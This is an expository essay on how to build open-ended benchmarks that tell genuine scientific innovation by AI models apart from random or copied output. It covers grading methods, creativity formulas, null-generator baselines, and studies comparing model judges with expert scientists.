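# Designing open-ended benchmarks that tell scientific innovation by AI models from random divergence

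## What open-ended benchmarks of AI research are asked to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different AI systems under the same conditions to compare their results. Most benchmarks used to track the progress of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) work like school exams. Somebody writes questions and their correct answers, then counts how many the model gets right. A typical example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that a web search would be of little help. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) reports that people with doctorates in other fields scored about 34% with free access to the web, while specialists scored 65–74%.

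An open-ended benchmark is also a fixed set of tasks, but the tasks have no single reference answer, sometimes because many answers are acceptable and some are better than others. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) presents STEMBench, a set of twelve such problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Workable methods already exist for all twelve, and the model has to write code that does well on unseen data. One task, on the Higgs boson, asks for an interval of uncertainty. Narrow intervals that miss the true value too often score worse than wider ones that contain it. Two good methods will produce different intervals, so they can't be graded by matching them to one correct answer.

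In other cases, nobody has an answer. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of 12,151 open problems from many disciplines, defines a research problem by its lack of a reference answer.

### Grading without an answer key

The cheapest grader is a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. This works when the answer is a concrete object with a property that a computer can test. A polynomial with some rare kind of symmetry may be beyond every known method of search, and yet a computer can quickly test any candidate that someone puts forward. (The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* rely on this; Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures progress in AI.)

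Programs can also grade submissions on a scale, as in STEMBench. Each task there has two reference scores, one from a submission that uses no knowledge of the field and one from a published method that the team reproduced. For the task of recognising sprays of particles from top quarks, these are 0.063 and 0.884. A model that scores 0.10 on this task has therefore done little more than a competent engineer who knows no physics could do. Avanesyan and colleagues tested eight models, and on seven of the twelve tasks at least one model's average beat the published method's score.

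Mathematicians mostly want proofs, though, and proofs are normally written in prose, so another mathematician has to read them to check them. Proofs written in the programming language Lean can be checked automatically. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of rules. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use Lean to grade attempts at 68 unsolved conjectures, nearly all from questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model succeeds if it proves a conjecture or its negation. A separate checker compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, so that a model cannot get credit for proving something that merely resembles the conjecture. The checker also rejects any proof that contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

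When Lean checks a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant and judge whether the proof contains a new idea. Bloom checked the meaning by reading each statement that software had translated for the benchmark. Judging novelty can be hard even for a famous problem, because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the problem may be solved by a small tweak of existing methods that everyone had missed.

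A lot of research yields neither a checkable object nor a theorem. For such work, benchmark designers often write a rubric, a list of points that a grader can mark one at a time. Abram describes a large one used in PaperBench, which asks AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task on their own) to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch. The designers wrote the rubric with the papers' authors, and it splits the job into 8,316 separately gradable pieces. A rubric makes the marking more consistent, but its writers have to foresee what a good answer would contain, which is awkward if they hope a model will come up with something nobody foresaw.

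Expert referees have less of this problem, or none. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom compare with their own, asked thirty referees to review 39 AI submissions as a journal would, with two or three referees for each and no names attached. The referees weighed novelty and exposition as well as correctness, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Someone has to repeat this work for the next AI system, and referees disagree, but they notice things that no program reports. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' comments on the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from Sauer's own work, which replaces a geometric space with a construction from a different branch of mathematics. The trick appeared in the solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's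 words, "could not be farther apart".

The last option is a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Model judges are fast and cheap, but they can badly misjudge open-ended ideas. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific ideas, rewrote highly cited hypotheses in its own format and gave them to a simple judge that emphasized originality. These landmark ideas averaged 4.78, while ideas produced by AI models averaged 5.20. This was partly because the landmark ideas were in the judge's training data, so it marked them down as already known, while it rated fluent recombinations with no findable precedent as highly original. The benchmark's current judge was developed over seven rounds of calibration.

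### From exams to unsolved problems

All of this takes much more work than grading against an answer key, and there was little need for it until models recently mastered the exams. On GPQA, the best models now exceed 90% on some evaluations, well above the specialists' scores. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old design as a text-only task that is easy to grade and that an expert can do in several hours, and declares it obsolete. It proposes, among other replacements, tasks that no human knows how to do.

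AI systems improved quickly at mathematics. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compares the two events. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the announcement of the proof was four pages long and the formal proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The length of the formal proof helps show why a mechanical checker is useful.

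A second reason for the move, which would hold even if the exams were still hard, is that a model with web access can look things up. Abram notes that a problem with a known solution may only test retrieval, while a problem without one may leave the examiner nothing to mark against. *OpenFrontiers* shows how much retrieval can matter. It gave seven AI agents forty problems with known solutions and accepted only proofs in Lean. Without web access, the agents solved between zero and seven problems each. With it, the best agent solved 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

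Adamczewski and Bloom chose open problems because an unsolved problem has no complete solution to look up, and because success on one directly measures what people want to know, which is whether AI can push a field forward. They gave five AI systems $300 of computing for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. This result would give a reader a more modest impression of what AI can do than the Riemann proof would, but the two are compatible, since an announcement concerns one success and a benchmark also counts the failures, at a budget that everyone can see.

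### Two strange proposals

Solving an open problem is not quite the same as having a new idea. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes the question of whether AI can come up with "new ideas" at all. It gives the impression that, as of August 2026, mathematicians saw AI's insights as the sort that people regularly have too. Two months later, Sauer called the two solutions "deeply creative". It is hard to know what would settle this disagreement.

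In July 2026 Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication, such as the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A second rule of the same type undoes this one by subtracting y². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space around each point, and for the rule above it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that, in any number of dimensions, whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some rule of the same type undoes the first. The counterexample is an explicit rule that can be written as three polynomials.

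If changing one coefficient in the three polynomials made the determinant vary from place to place, the new set would be worthless, whereas the original refutes a famous conjecture. But both sets look arbitrary, and nobody could tell on first reading which is which, so a judge who marked for unusualness would have to give them the same score.

In this case, a computer can separate them by computing the determinant and checking that the rule sends two particular points to the same place, which means that nothing can undo it. Most scientific proposals are harder to check. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Apodex, includes a task in which an AI model ranks chemical compounds that might protect neurons in a laboratory model of Parkinson's disease. The top candidates then go into a cell-survival experiment that has no results yet. Until it does,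 an inspired ranking and a bizarre one may look much the same, although the designers have sealed some other evidence to score the rankings against in the meantime.

Even a perfect check of whether an idea works would not show whether the system is likely to find another. If a program had printed sets of polynomials at random until one passed, the counterexample would be just as good, but nobody would expect the program to do as well on the next problem. A benchmark of innovation therefore has to test both whether an idea works and whether the system reaches working ideas more often than luck or copying would. Output that meets both conditions is innovation, whereas random divergence departs from what is known without any guidance from what would work.

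### Four criteria for a task

Whether a benchmark can make this distinction depends a good deal on which tasks go into it. Four criteria seem to help:

1. The difficulty should span several fields, so that the standard methods of any one of them are not enough. This is meant to rule out a model that succeeds by running a known procedure on a new input.
2. The target should matter, in the judgement of people who know the subject and who gave that judgement before anyone had a solution. Otherwise a model can collect points for novelties that nobody wanted, or for problems that stayed open only because nobody had tried them.
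3. The task should supply a starting point, such as a partial method or a clue, that narrows the search without containing the solution. The aim is to rule out wandering: a system that ignores the clue and varies things at random should do visibly worse than one that can use it.
4. A reliable check should exist for at least some of the conditions that a good answer must meet, even if no check covers all of them. This removes proposals that read well and fail.

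No single source gives the whole list, though benchmark designers have separately arrived at parts of it. The closest match is a call on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular maker of mathematics videos, for mathematics problems that are open, hard, interesting, verifiable and solvable. A problem counts as hard if at least two professional mathematicians have tried to solve it, and as interesting if a solution would merit publication in a specialist journal and might well lead to further mathematics.

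*ALPS* (2026), a test of creativity in mathematical construction, has three requirements. A program must be able to check the answers, there must be a supply of new problems so that the answers aren't in the training data, and no known general procedure should be enough to solve the problems. The third requirement has the same purpose as the criterion about several fields.

Wang and colleagues required each problem to have an identifiable beneficiary and a solution that people can recognise objectively. They excluded questions where success depended on unstructured expert opinion. They collected 423 problems this way and included twenty in the first release.

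Starting points are the least familiar item. Wang and colleagues come close when they require every problem to break down into intermediate tasks, but a list of stages doesn't necessarily give a clue about how to complete them. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a paper on creative reasoning in language models, describes a trade-off in existing creativity tests that supports giving such a clue. Wide-open tasks produce varied answers, but it is hard to judge objectively whether any of them works. Better-defined tasks are easier to assess but restrict the answers a model can give. A starting point is meant to be a compromise between the two, but a vague clue leaves the search as wide as before, and one that reveals too much leaves the model very little to find.

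## Innovation and random divergence defined

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is new and either useful or at least fit for its purpose. They include the second condition because novelty alone is so easy to achieve. Anyone can produce a string of words that nobody has written before by picking a dozen at random from a dictionary, and a computer can do this millions of times an hour.

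Newness also needs a reference point. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote about creativity in people and computers, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a new idea only in the first sense, which is probably enough for judging the child's ability.

A benchmark designer can't easily establish whether a language model's idea is new to the world or new to the model. A search of the literature may miss an old paper that puts the idea in different words. To find out whether the idea is new to the model, the designer would have to search the training data, which most AI companies don't publish. Even an idea that appears in no journal could be a paraphrase of something the model has seen, and the model could have worked out a fifty-year-old idea for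 itself.

### A formula for a single idea

The psychologist Dean Simonton expressed creativity as a product of three factors:

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

All quantities run from 0 to 1. Here p is the idea's initial probability (how likely its author was to come up with it at the start), u is its utility, and v is how much the author already knew about that utility. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

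| Idea | p | u | v | Novelty alone (1 − p) | Creativity (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random idea | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Innovation | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Textbook answer | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |

A measure of novelty alone ranks the random idea first. Simonton's formula ranks it a distant second because the formula multiplies the idea's other scores by its very low utility. The textbook answer scores zero, even though it works perfectly, because its author already knew it would work.

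If a benchmark averaged the three factors instead of multiplying them, the random idea would score 0.67 and the innovation 0.88. An idea could then get about three quarters of a real discovery's score just by being odd and unpredictable.

The formula can also score a lucky guess above an innovation. Suppose that a random idea, again with p = 0.01 and v = 0, happens to have a utility of 0.9. Its creativity is then about 0.89, compared with the innovation's 0.68, because the formula scores an idea higher when its author had no idea whether it would work. That may be a reasonable way to describe one idea, but it would be misleading as a score for an AI system. If one random idea in a thousand turns out this well, the average creativity over the thousand is still about 0.02.

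Nobody can measure these quantities well for a real research idea, either. A researcher can estimate p for a model by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the idea comes up. But the idea's utility may take years to show, and it's unclear how anyone would measure what the model knew about that utility beforehand.

### Chance in the creative process

Simonton gave credit to blindness because he accepted the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 theory that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. He became its best-known advocate. In this theory, the creator varies an idea in many ways, keeps the fittest versions, and repeats this until something good enough appears. If the theory is right, chance is part of real creation, so a benchmark can't dismiss a system merely because it relies on random variation.

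Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, finds two meanings in Simonton's use of "blind". One is that chance, or something like it, generates the variants, usually without the creator's awareness. The other is that the creator can't be certain whether an idea is a step towards the finished work. A careful expert could easily have this uncertainty without generating ideas by chance.

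Some of Simonton's evidence came from the 45 dated sketches that Picasso made for *Guernica*. Simonton separated the figures in them into 79 images and asked people to order these by how close they seemed to the final painting. They largely agreed on the order, and it suggested that Picasso's progress had been uneven. In one sketch that Picasso never used, a mother carries her dead child up a ladder. Simonton took such false starts as a sign of blind variation.

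Gabora objects that Darwin's theory doesn't predict false starts of this kind, since living things have many mechanisms that prevent sudden large changes. The main objection, however, is that natural selection explains how a species adapts only if the variation is close to random. If a painter's expertise steers which sketches get made, then expertise explains much of the result and selection explains less. By then Simonton had conceded that expertise and strategy play a substantial, though subsidiary, part. Gabora thinks this concession amounts to abandoning the theory. Each sketch also changes the standard by which the painter judges the next, so the sketches never compete under the same standard. Gabora thinks creative people come up with a few possibilities intelligently, because human memory connects things that share features even if nobody has linked them before.

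The objection seems strong against the claim that creativity is Darwinian, but less so against the more modest claim that creators often can't tell in advance what will work. Gabora's account is compatible with that more modest claim. The two sides disagree about how much of the creative work happens before testing starts.

One AI system might generate a million candidates and discard nearly all of them, while another generates three, and both might submit the same answer. The answer alone may not be enough to tell which process produced it. It makes more sense to compare the whole system, including whatever it uses to discard bad ideas, with a baseline that has no insight but gets the same number of attempts. If the AI system can call the benchmark's verifier without limit, the baseline should be able to as well. Otherwise the AI system gets credit for filtering that the verifier did.

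### Null generators

A null generator is a deliberately uninsightful system of this sort. Its score shows what a benchmark awards without insight. Three kinds seem useful.

A random generator picks from the permitted answers without regard to what would work. It would choose random coefficients for a polynomial problem and random labels for a classification task. Its score shows how well a system can do through luck and following the required format.

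A recombining generator joins pieces of existing work. For example, it may take a method from one paper and a problem from another and put both into a standard sentence. The result is often new to history and reads like research. Of the three generators, this one is the hardest to interpret, because much real research also combines existing work. An AI system that beats it has shown a meaningful skill, which is choosing combinations better than chance.

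A retrieving generator looks up the closest published solution and submits it, perhaps reworded. It gives an estimate of contamination, meaning how much of the answer was already available to the model. The agents in *OpenFrontiers* that solved far more problems once they had web access mostly behaved like retrieving generators.

The comparison has to cover many tasks. Suppose a null generator has a 1% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, independently of the others. Over a hundred tasks it has a 63% chance of at least one success, so a single success by an AI system would be very weak evidence that the system does better than the null generator. The null generator would solve ten or more tasks only about once in 13 million runs, so ten successes would be much stronger evidence.

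### Tests that reward distance

The simplest automatic tests of creativity measure only how far apart ideas are. In the Divergent Association Task, developed for people, the test-taker tries to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on which words tend to appear near it in ordinary text. The score is the average distance between pairs of words, multiplied by 100.

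Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, wrote a simple program that chooses words by these distances alone, which makes it a null generator for this test. It scored 94.1, compared with an average of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. The best model in the study, GPT-5.4, averaged 91.7.

The test might still be useful if models with high scores also tended to do better creative work. Schapiro and colleagues gave four such tests to 55 models and compared the results with seven benchmarks covering creative writing, variety of output, combining concepts, and scientific ideas. They computed two numbers for each pair of test and benchmark. Validity is the correlation between the two scores. Specificity is the correlation that remains after removing the part of the benchmark score that general ability, as measured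 by the MMLU-Pro exam, predicts. They computed specificity because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two scores can be correlated even if they don't both reflect creativity.

The Remote Associates Test asks for one word that goes with three others ("cheese" for cottage, Swiss and cake). The correction lowers its correlation with one writing benchmark, based on users' votes, from 0.62 to 0.15. The Divergent Association Task's correlation with the same benchmark falls only from 0.49 to 0.39, and the task has significant specificity on all three writing benchmarks.

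A test's validity limits its specificity. If a test has validity r, and the benchmark's correlation with general ability is R, the absolute value of its specificity can be at most r√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − r²). For the writing benchmark based on votes, R is 0.87. A test that matched this benchmark perfectly would have r = 1, and its specificity could not exceed √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49, because it would reflect general ability as strongly as the benchmark does.

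None of the four tests had significant specificity for scientific ideas. The comparison covered only about twenty models, so it could have detected only correlations above roughly 0.56, and a weaker one may exist. The benchmark it used, LiveIdeaBench, is also a doubtful standard. Model judges score each idea on five dimensions, including originality and feasibility, and the benchmark averages the scores, so an original but infeasible idea loses only part of its score.

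None of the tests predicted variety of output either, even though one of them asks for words that are as different as possible. One possible reason is that a model has learned one good list and repeats it. GPT-5.4 included "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of distinct words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

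Another approach measures how unusual the text itself is. Perplexity, for example, measures how improbable a piece of writing is under a language model, which makes it a natural estimate of 1 − p. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 513 accepted and 513 rejected submissions to a machine-learning conference, grouped by reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation so that the main remaining difference would be the ideas. The accepted papers had an average perplexity of 8.62 and the rejected ones 8.50, with a spread of about 1.6 for each. A measure of how many phrases don't appear elsewhere on the web gave 0.71 for both, and a model judge was no better at telling them apart.

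Acceptance is a rough proxy for creativity, so mislabelled papers may account for some of this failure. A simpler explanation is that unusual ideas are also often written in ordinary sentences. For example, a mathematician with a surprising new theorem will probably still begin with "Let G be a finite group".

### Counting valid and different answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four small artificial tasks designed to count originality exactly. One uses a hidden network of parents and children. The model trains on triples of two children followed by their shared parent, and must then produce new triples that are true of the network. The paper compares this to writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", which requires having the punchline in mind before writing the question. In another task, the model produces triangles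 in a network, and in the last two it produces scrambled lists of links that form a circle or a line when put in order.

A program then counts the outputs that are coherent, absent from the training data, and different from one another, and divides that count by the total number of outputs. Suppose a model produces 100 triples, of which 60 are copies of training examples and 15 are false. If the remaining 25 contain only ten different triples, the score is 0.10.

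Two of the null generators do badly on this score. Random triples will rarely share a parent, and a generator that retrieves training examples gets exactly zero. But a recombining generator would do very well, because a short program could reconstruct the network from the examples, pick a parent, and then pick two of its children. The task is meant to capture what Boden called combinational creativity, the joining of familiar ideas. It can't be used to distinguish a clever combination from a mechanical one, because every true combination in the network is as good as any other.

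Nagarajan and colleagues mainly wanted to compare ways of training models. Language models normally learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the task with parents and children, a model trained this way is given the two children before it has to predict the parent, so it learns the easy rule of naming the parent they share. It never learns to choose the parent first, which is the sensible way to make up a new triple. When the team trained a two-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens at once, its score rose nearly fivefold on the tasks about triples and triangles, and it copied much less.

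Nagarajan and colleagues also put a string of meaningless characters in front of each training example and gave the trained model new strings at test time. The model then produced varied and valid answers even when it always chose the most probable next token. They don't know why this works so well, but it shows that random input can lead to orderly output, so noise in a system isn't a sign that its results are random divergence. However, they tested only small models, and they describe the skills in these tasks as necessary for creativity but far from sufficient.

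In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead addressed the problem that scientists often have data that fit several explanations equally well. They designed three kinds of puzzle for which a program can list every explanation that fits. In the first, the model learns which parts of a network react to a disturbance in another part, and proposes which parts influence which. In the second, it sees a pile of blocks from above and proposes a three-dimensional arrangement. In the third, it proposes logical formulas that link the traits of parents to a trait of their offspring.

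The model usually gets as many attempts as there are explanations on the list. Validity is the share of its proposals that fit the data, uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal, and recovery is the share of the full list that it finds. On the hardest version of the formula puzzle, GPT-4o had slightly higher validity than GPT-5 (68% against 65%), but it mostly found the same few answers, so it recovered only 14% of the list while GPT-5 recovered 48%.

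Stronger models do this too when the list is long. With 160 possible networks or 125 arrangements of blocks, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 proposed only valid answers, but recovered between 58% and 79% of the list. Chen and colleagues give a formula for how much random sampling would recover. If a program picks M times at random from a list of M explanations, with repeats allowed, its expected recovery is 1 − (1 − 1/M)^M, which is about 63% for lists of this length. The models therefore covered the valid answers about as thoroughly as random draws would. If they could see their earlier proposals, as the description of the puzzles suggests, they should have done much better.

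On the formula puzzle, Chen and colleagues tried several settings for how randomly a model chooses words and found no consistent improvement. When they allowed three times as many attempts, Gemini's recovery rate fell by about ten percentage points.

A case with real data on six yeast genes shows why a benchmark should measure both validity and uniqueness. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all had a uniqueness of 86%, so a test of uniqueness alone would have scored them equally. But every proposal from Gemini and DeepSeek fitted the data, and none of Claude's did.

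However, a system can achieve high recovery without insight. In the puzzle with blocks, the view from above shows which columns contain blocks, and gravity rules out gaps, so only the heights are unknown. Three columns of one to five blocks give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 arrangements. A program that lists every combination of heights would find all of them and beat every model. Chen and colleagues say that they aren't measuring real scientific discovery, and this seems right. Their scores work well for the narrower task of detecting systems that keep repeating the same ideas.

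### Novelty and performance on engineering tasks

*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses problems closer to real research. It started with 197 problems, mostly from scientific and engineering competitions, and kept 18 that have good solutions but could still have better ones. Each submission gets two scores, performance gain and novelty. Performance gain is the submission's result minus the best known result, so a positive number means a new record. Novelty is the distance between the submission's method and the most similar known method. A model judge measures the distance between two methods by rating how much they differ on each of six aspects, from 0 to 4, and a program converts the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

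Under this scheme, innovation can mean a much better result, a very different method with a similar result, or both. A submission with a very different method and a much worse result counts as unsuccessful exploration. The scheme scores the quality of the result and the difference in method separately instead of averaging them, so an unusual method can't make up for a bad result.

The team tested three agent programs on ten of the tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the underlying model. Each agent had up to twelve hours per run and three runs per task, and the best one counted. None of them beat the best known solution on any task. On two tasks, no agent managed a valid submission. (Newer models are far stronger, so the result says more about the scoring method than about what AI can do today.)

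The highest novelty score in the experiment, 83, went to a submission for recognising genetic treatments from pictures of cells. Its performance was 0.09, while the best known solution scored 99.76. Random guessing among the competition's 1,108 treatments would also score about 0.09. A submission only has to run and have the right format to receive a novelty score, so this one qualified even though it had apparently learned nothing about cells.

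Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents have enough novel ideas and that their main problem is carrying them out correctly. The scores can't establish this, because a good idea with buggy code and a bad idea with perfect code can both score high on novelty and perform terribly. Someone would have to fix the bugs and rerun the programs to tell them apart.

Asking for novelty also didn't help much. When the team told one agent to be more innovative on three tasks, its performance got worse on all three. Its novelty score rose on two and fell from 71 to 50 on the third.

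The novelty score itself has had only a small check against human opinion. Zhang and colleagues used eleven sets of three solutions and compared people's and the model judge's views on which of two solutions was further from the third. The views matched in nine sets. Eight of the eleven sets were short programs, and the other three were published methods from different areas of AI, each rated by a single doctoral student. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the judge mainly rates the long, messy submissions that agents produce, and none of the eleven sets contained solutions like that.

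### Useful and defective hallucinations

A hallucination is usually a model's confident statement of something false. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, suspected that some hallucinations contain worthwhile ideas, and built the benchmark HIC-Bench to separate those from the rest. It has 100 open-ended tasks from ten fields. One task is to design a transport system that uses quantum levitation to reduce traffic. Six models answered each task ten times.

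Two model judges rate every answer for originality, feasibility and value on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it gets at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. It counts as defective if it contradicts established science, makes things up or doesn't address the task. Everything else is neutral. The thresholds work somewhat like Simonton's multiplication, because a very original answer with no value doesn't qualify. But they don't require the answer to contain anything false, so a sound new idea would also count as an "intelligent hallucination".

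DeepSeek-R1 did best by a wide margin. With a strict prompt, 52.6% of its answers were intelligent and 1.2% were defective. When the prompt no longer required feasibility or logical rigour, the intelligent share rose to 71.1% and the defective share fell to 0.3%. Yang and colleagues take results like these as a sign that models can become more creative without making more errors.

The evidence for this is thin, though it may be true. The prompts limited answers to 70 tokens, or about fifty words, so an answer could propose magnetic grids under the road but had no room to explain how they would work. Nobody built or simulated any of the ideas, so the ratings of value and feasibility are impressions. The judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were also two of the six models under test. With the looser prompt, the average feasibility of DeepSeek-R1's answers fell from 3.75 to 3.57, which was still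 above the threshold of 3, so the drop did little to stop the share of answers classed as intelligent from rising.

HIC-Bench also combines its results into one score, which is 0.6 times the share of intelligent answers plus 0.4 times the share of neutral ones. A retrieving generator that answered every question with a correct and relevant textbook passage would give only neutral answers and score 40%. That is higher than the scores of GPT-4o mini (38.6%) and the smaller of two Qwen models (37.6%) with the strict prompt.

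## How well people and models judge new ideas

A program that measures how unusual an idea is doesn't show whether the idea is good. The simplest remedy is to use a judge who might be able to assess its quality, such as a scientist in the field or a language model trained on much of the field's literature. Several recent studies have tested how reliable such judgements are.

### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own puzzles

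*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. The team invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted from each paper the puzzle it addressed, the background facts and the paper's own hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle worded so closely to those hypotheses that it would have revealed them. They then gave 26 models only the puzzle and the background, and each model proposed its own hypotheses.

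Each author received five hypotheses generated from their own paper, chosen to differ in meaning as much as possible. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated their willingness to pursue it. In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After the team removed careless responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people remained.

Few judges could be better informed, since these scientists had all worked on the exact puzzle. However, they knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they had already published their own answers. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled theirs, even though they rated these as less novel. In a statistical model of their willingness, a hypothesis's probability of being true had a weight of 0.31 and its novelty only 0.12. Highly cited scientists rated the AI's hypotheses no lower than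 their colleagues did but were less willing to pursue them. A benchmark that asked scientists which ideas they would pursue would therefore partly measure how familiar the ideas were and how senior the panel was.

Rating ideas one at a time can't reveal that models rarely propose null hypotheses, and a scientist who reads five sensible hypotheses has no reason to notice it either. A null hypothesis here is a prediction that an effect people might expect is absent. Only 0.8% of the human papers proposed one, and all 26 models did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human paper proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Showing the models more of the paper didn't close the gap, and systems that could search the web rarely proposed null hypotheses either. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn this habit from journals, which publish few null results.

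Models that answer straight away produced hypotheses that were more alike than those from people. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced a range of hypotheses about as wide as the human one. A benchmark that relies on ratings would need a separate measure of variety, such as the uniqueness score in *HypoSpace*, to detect this difference.

The survey doesn't show how far scientists agree with one another, because the scientists rated hypotheses from different papers. Bao and colleagues instead estimated agreement from the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Two independent sets of reviewers ranked a pair of papers from the same conference in the same order 61% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement probably arises because different people reviewed the two papers, and some reviewers are stricter than others.

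The agreement rate of 0.61 gives a rough idea of how accurate the reviewers were. Suppose that one paper in each pair is better, and that each set of reviewers independently picks it with probability a. The two sets agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.61 gives a ≈ 0.73, so the reviewers would prefer the worse paper about a quarter of the time.

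### Model judges against experts

Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scales as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. The models rated nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. When the team encouraged the models to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of their ratings rose by only 0.33 points.

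Two of the models also scored the authors' hypotheses for novelty. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the authors' hypotheses an average of 4.36 and the AI's 6.67. The scientists rated only the AI's hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether this gap is real. But *AgentIdeaBench* had a similar problem with its first judge, which preferred AI ideas to landmark human ones.

A model can do better if it learns from experts' ratings. The team converted the ratings into pairs, such as "this scientist found hypothesis A more novel than hypothesis B", and used them to train a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, as a reward model. A reward model gives each hypothesis a score s. In the standard version of the method, the probability that a scientist prefers A to B is

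1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

and training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. Bao and colleagues also made the model separate the scores further when a scientist's two ratings were further apart.

On unseen pairs of hypotheses, the biology version predicted which one a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time, and the social science version 64%. A leading general-purpose reward model was right 49% of the time. Ordinary model judges did somewhat better when they compared two hypotheses directly (53–61%), but their preferences shifted when the team reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

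The trained model's 69% can't be compared directly with the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, because the reviewers assessed whole papers, while the model predicted how one person would order a few short hypotheses. The model also learns a field's current preferences, so if biologists tend to underrate a certain kind of idea, it will probably do the same.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) examined model judges more closely, using a test set drawn partly from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The set has 154 novel papers, which ICLR accepted and rated in the top tenth of their research areas. Most of their reviewers praised their originality, and none disputed it. It also has 145 unoriginal papers, which ICLR rejected and rated in the bottom tenth, and whose originality most reviewers disputed. The other 154 entries are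 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated when given only the name of a research area. The team removed experimental results from the human abstracts so that every entry would read as an idea.

Six models then judged pairs consisting of one novel paper and one less novel idea from the same area. The table shows how often they failed to pick the novel paper. Each judge gave six verdicts on each pair, three for each order of presentation, and an even split counted as a failure.

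| Model judge | Failures, both ideas human | Failures, less novel idea by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 22% |

These pairs should have been easy, since they come from opposite ends of the scale. All but one of the judges did worse when the less novel idea came from an AI model, which is the case that matters for a benchmark. (Many of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were ties. With half credit for those, its failure rate was 43%.)

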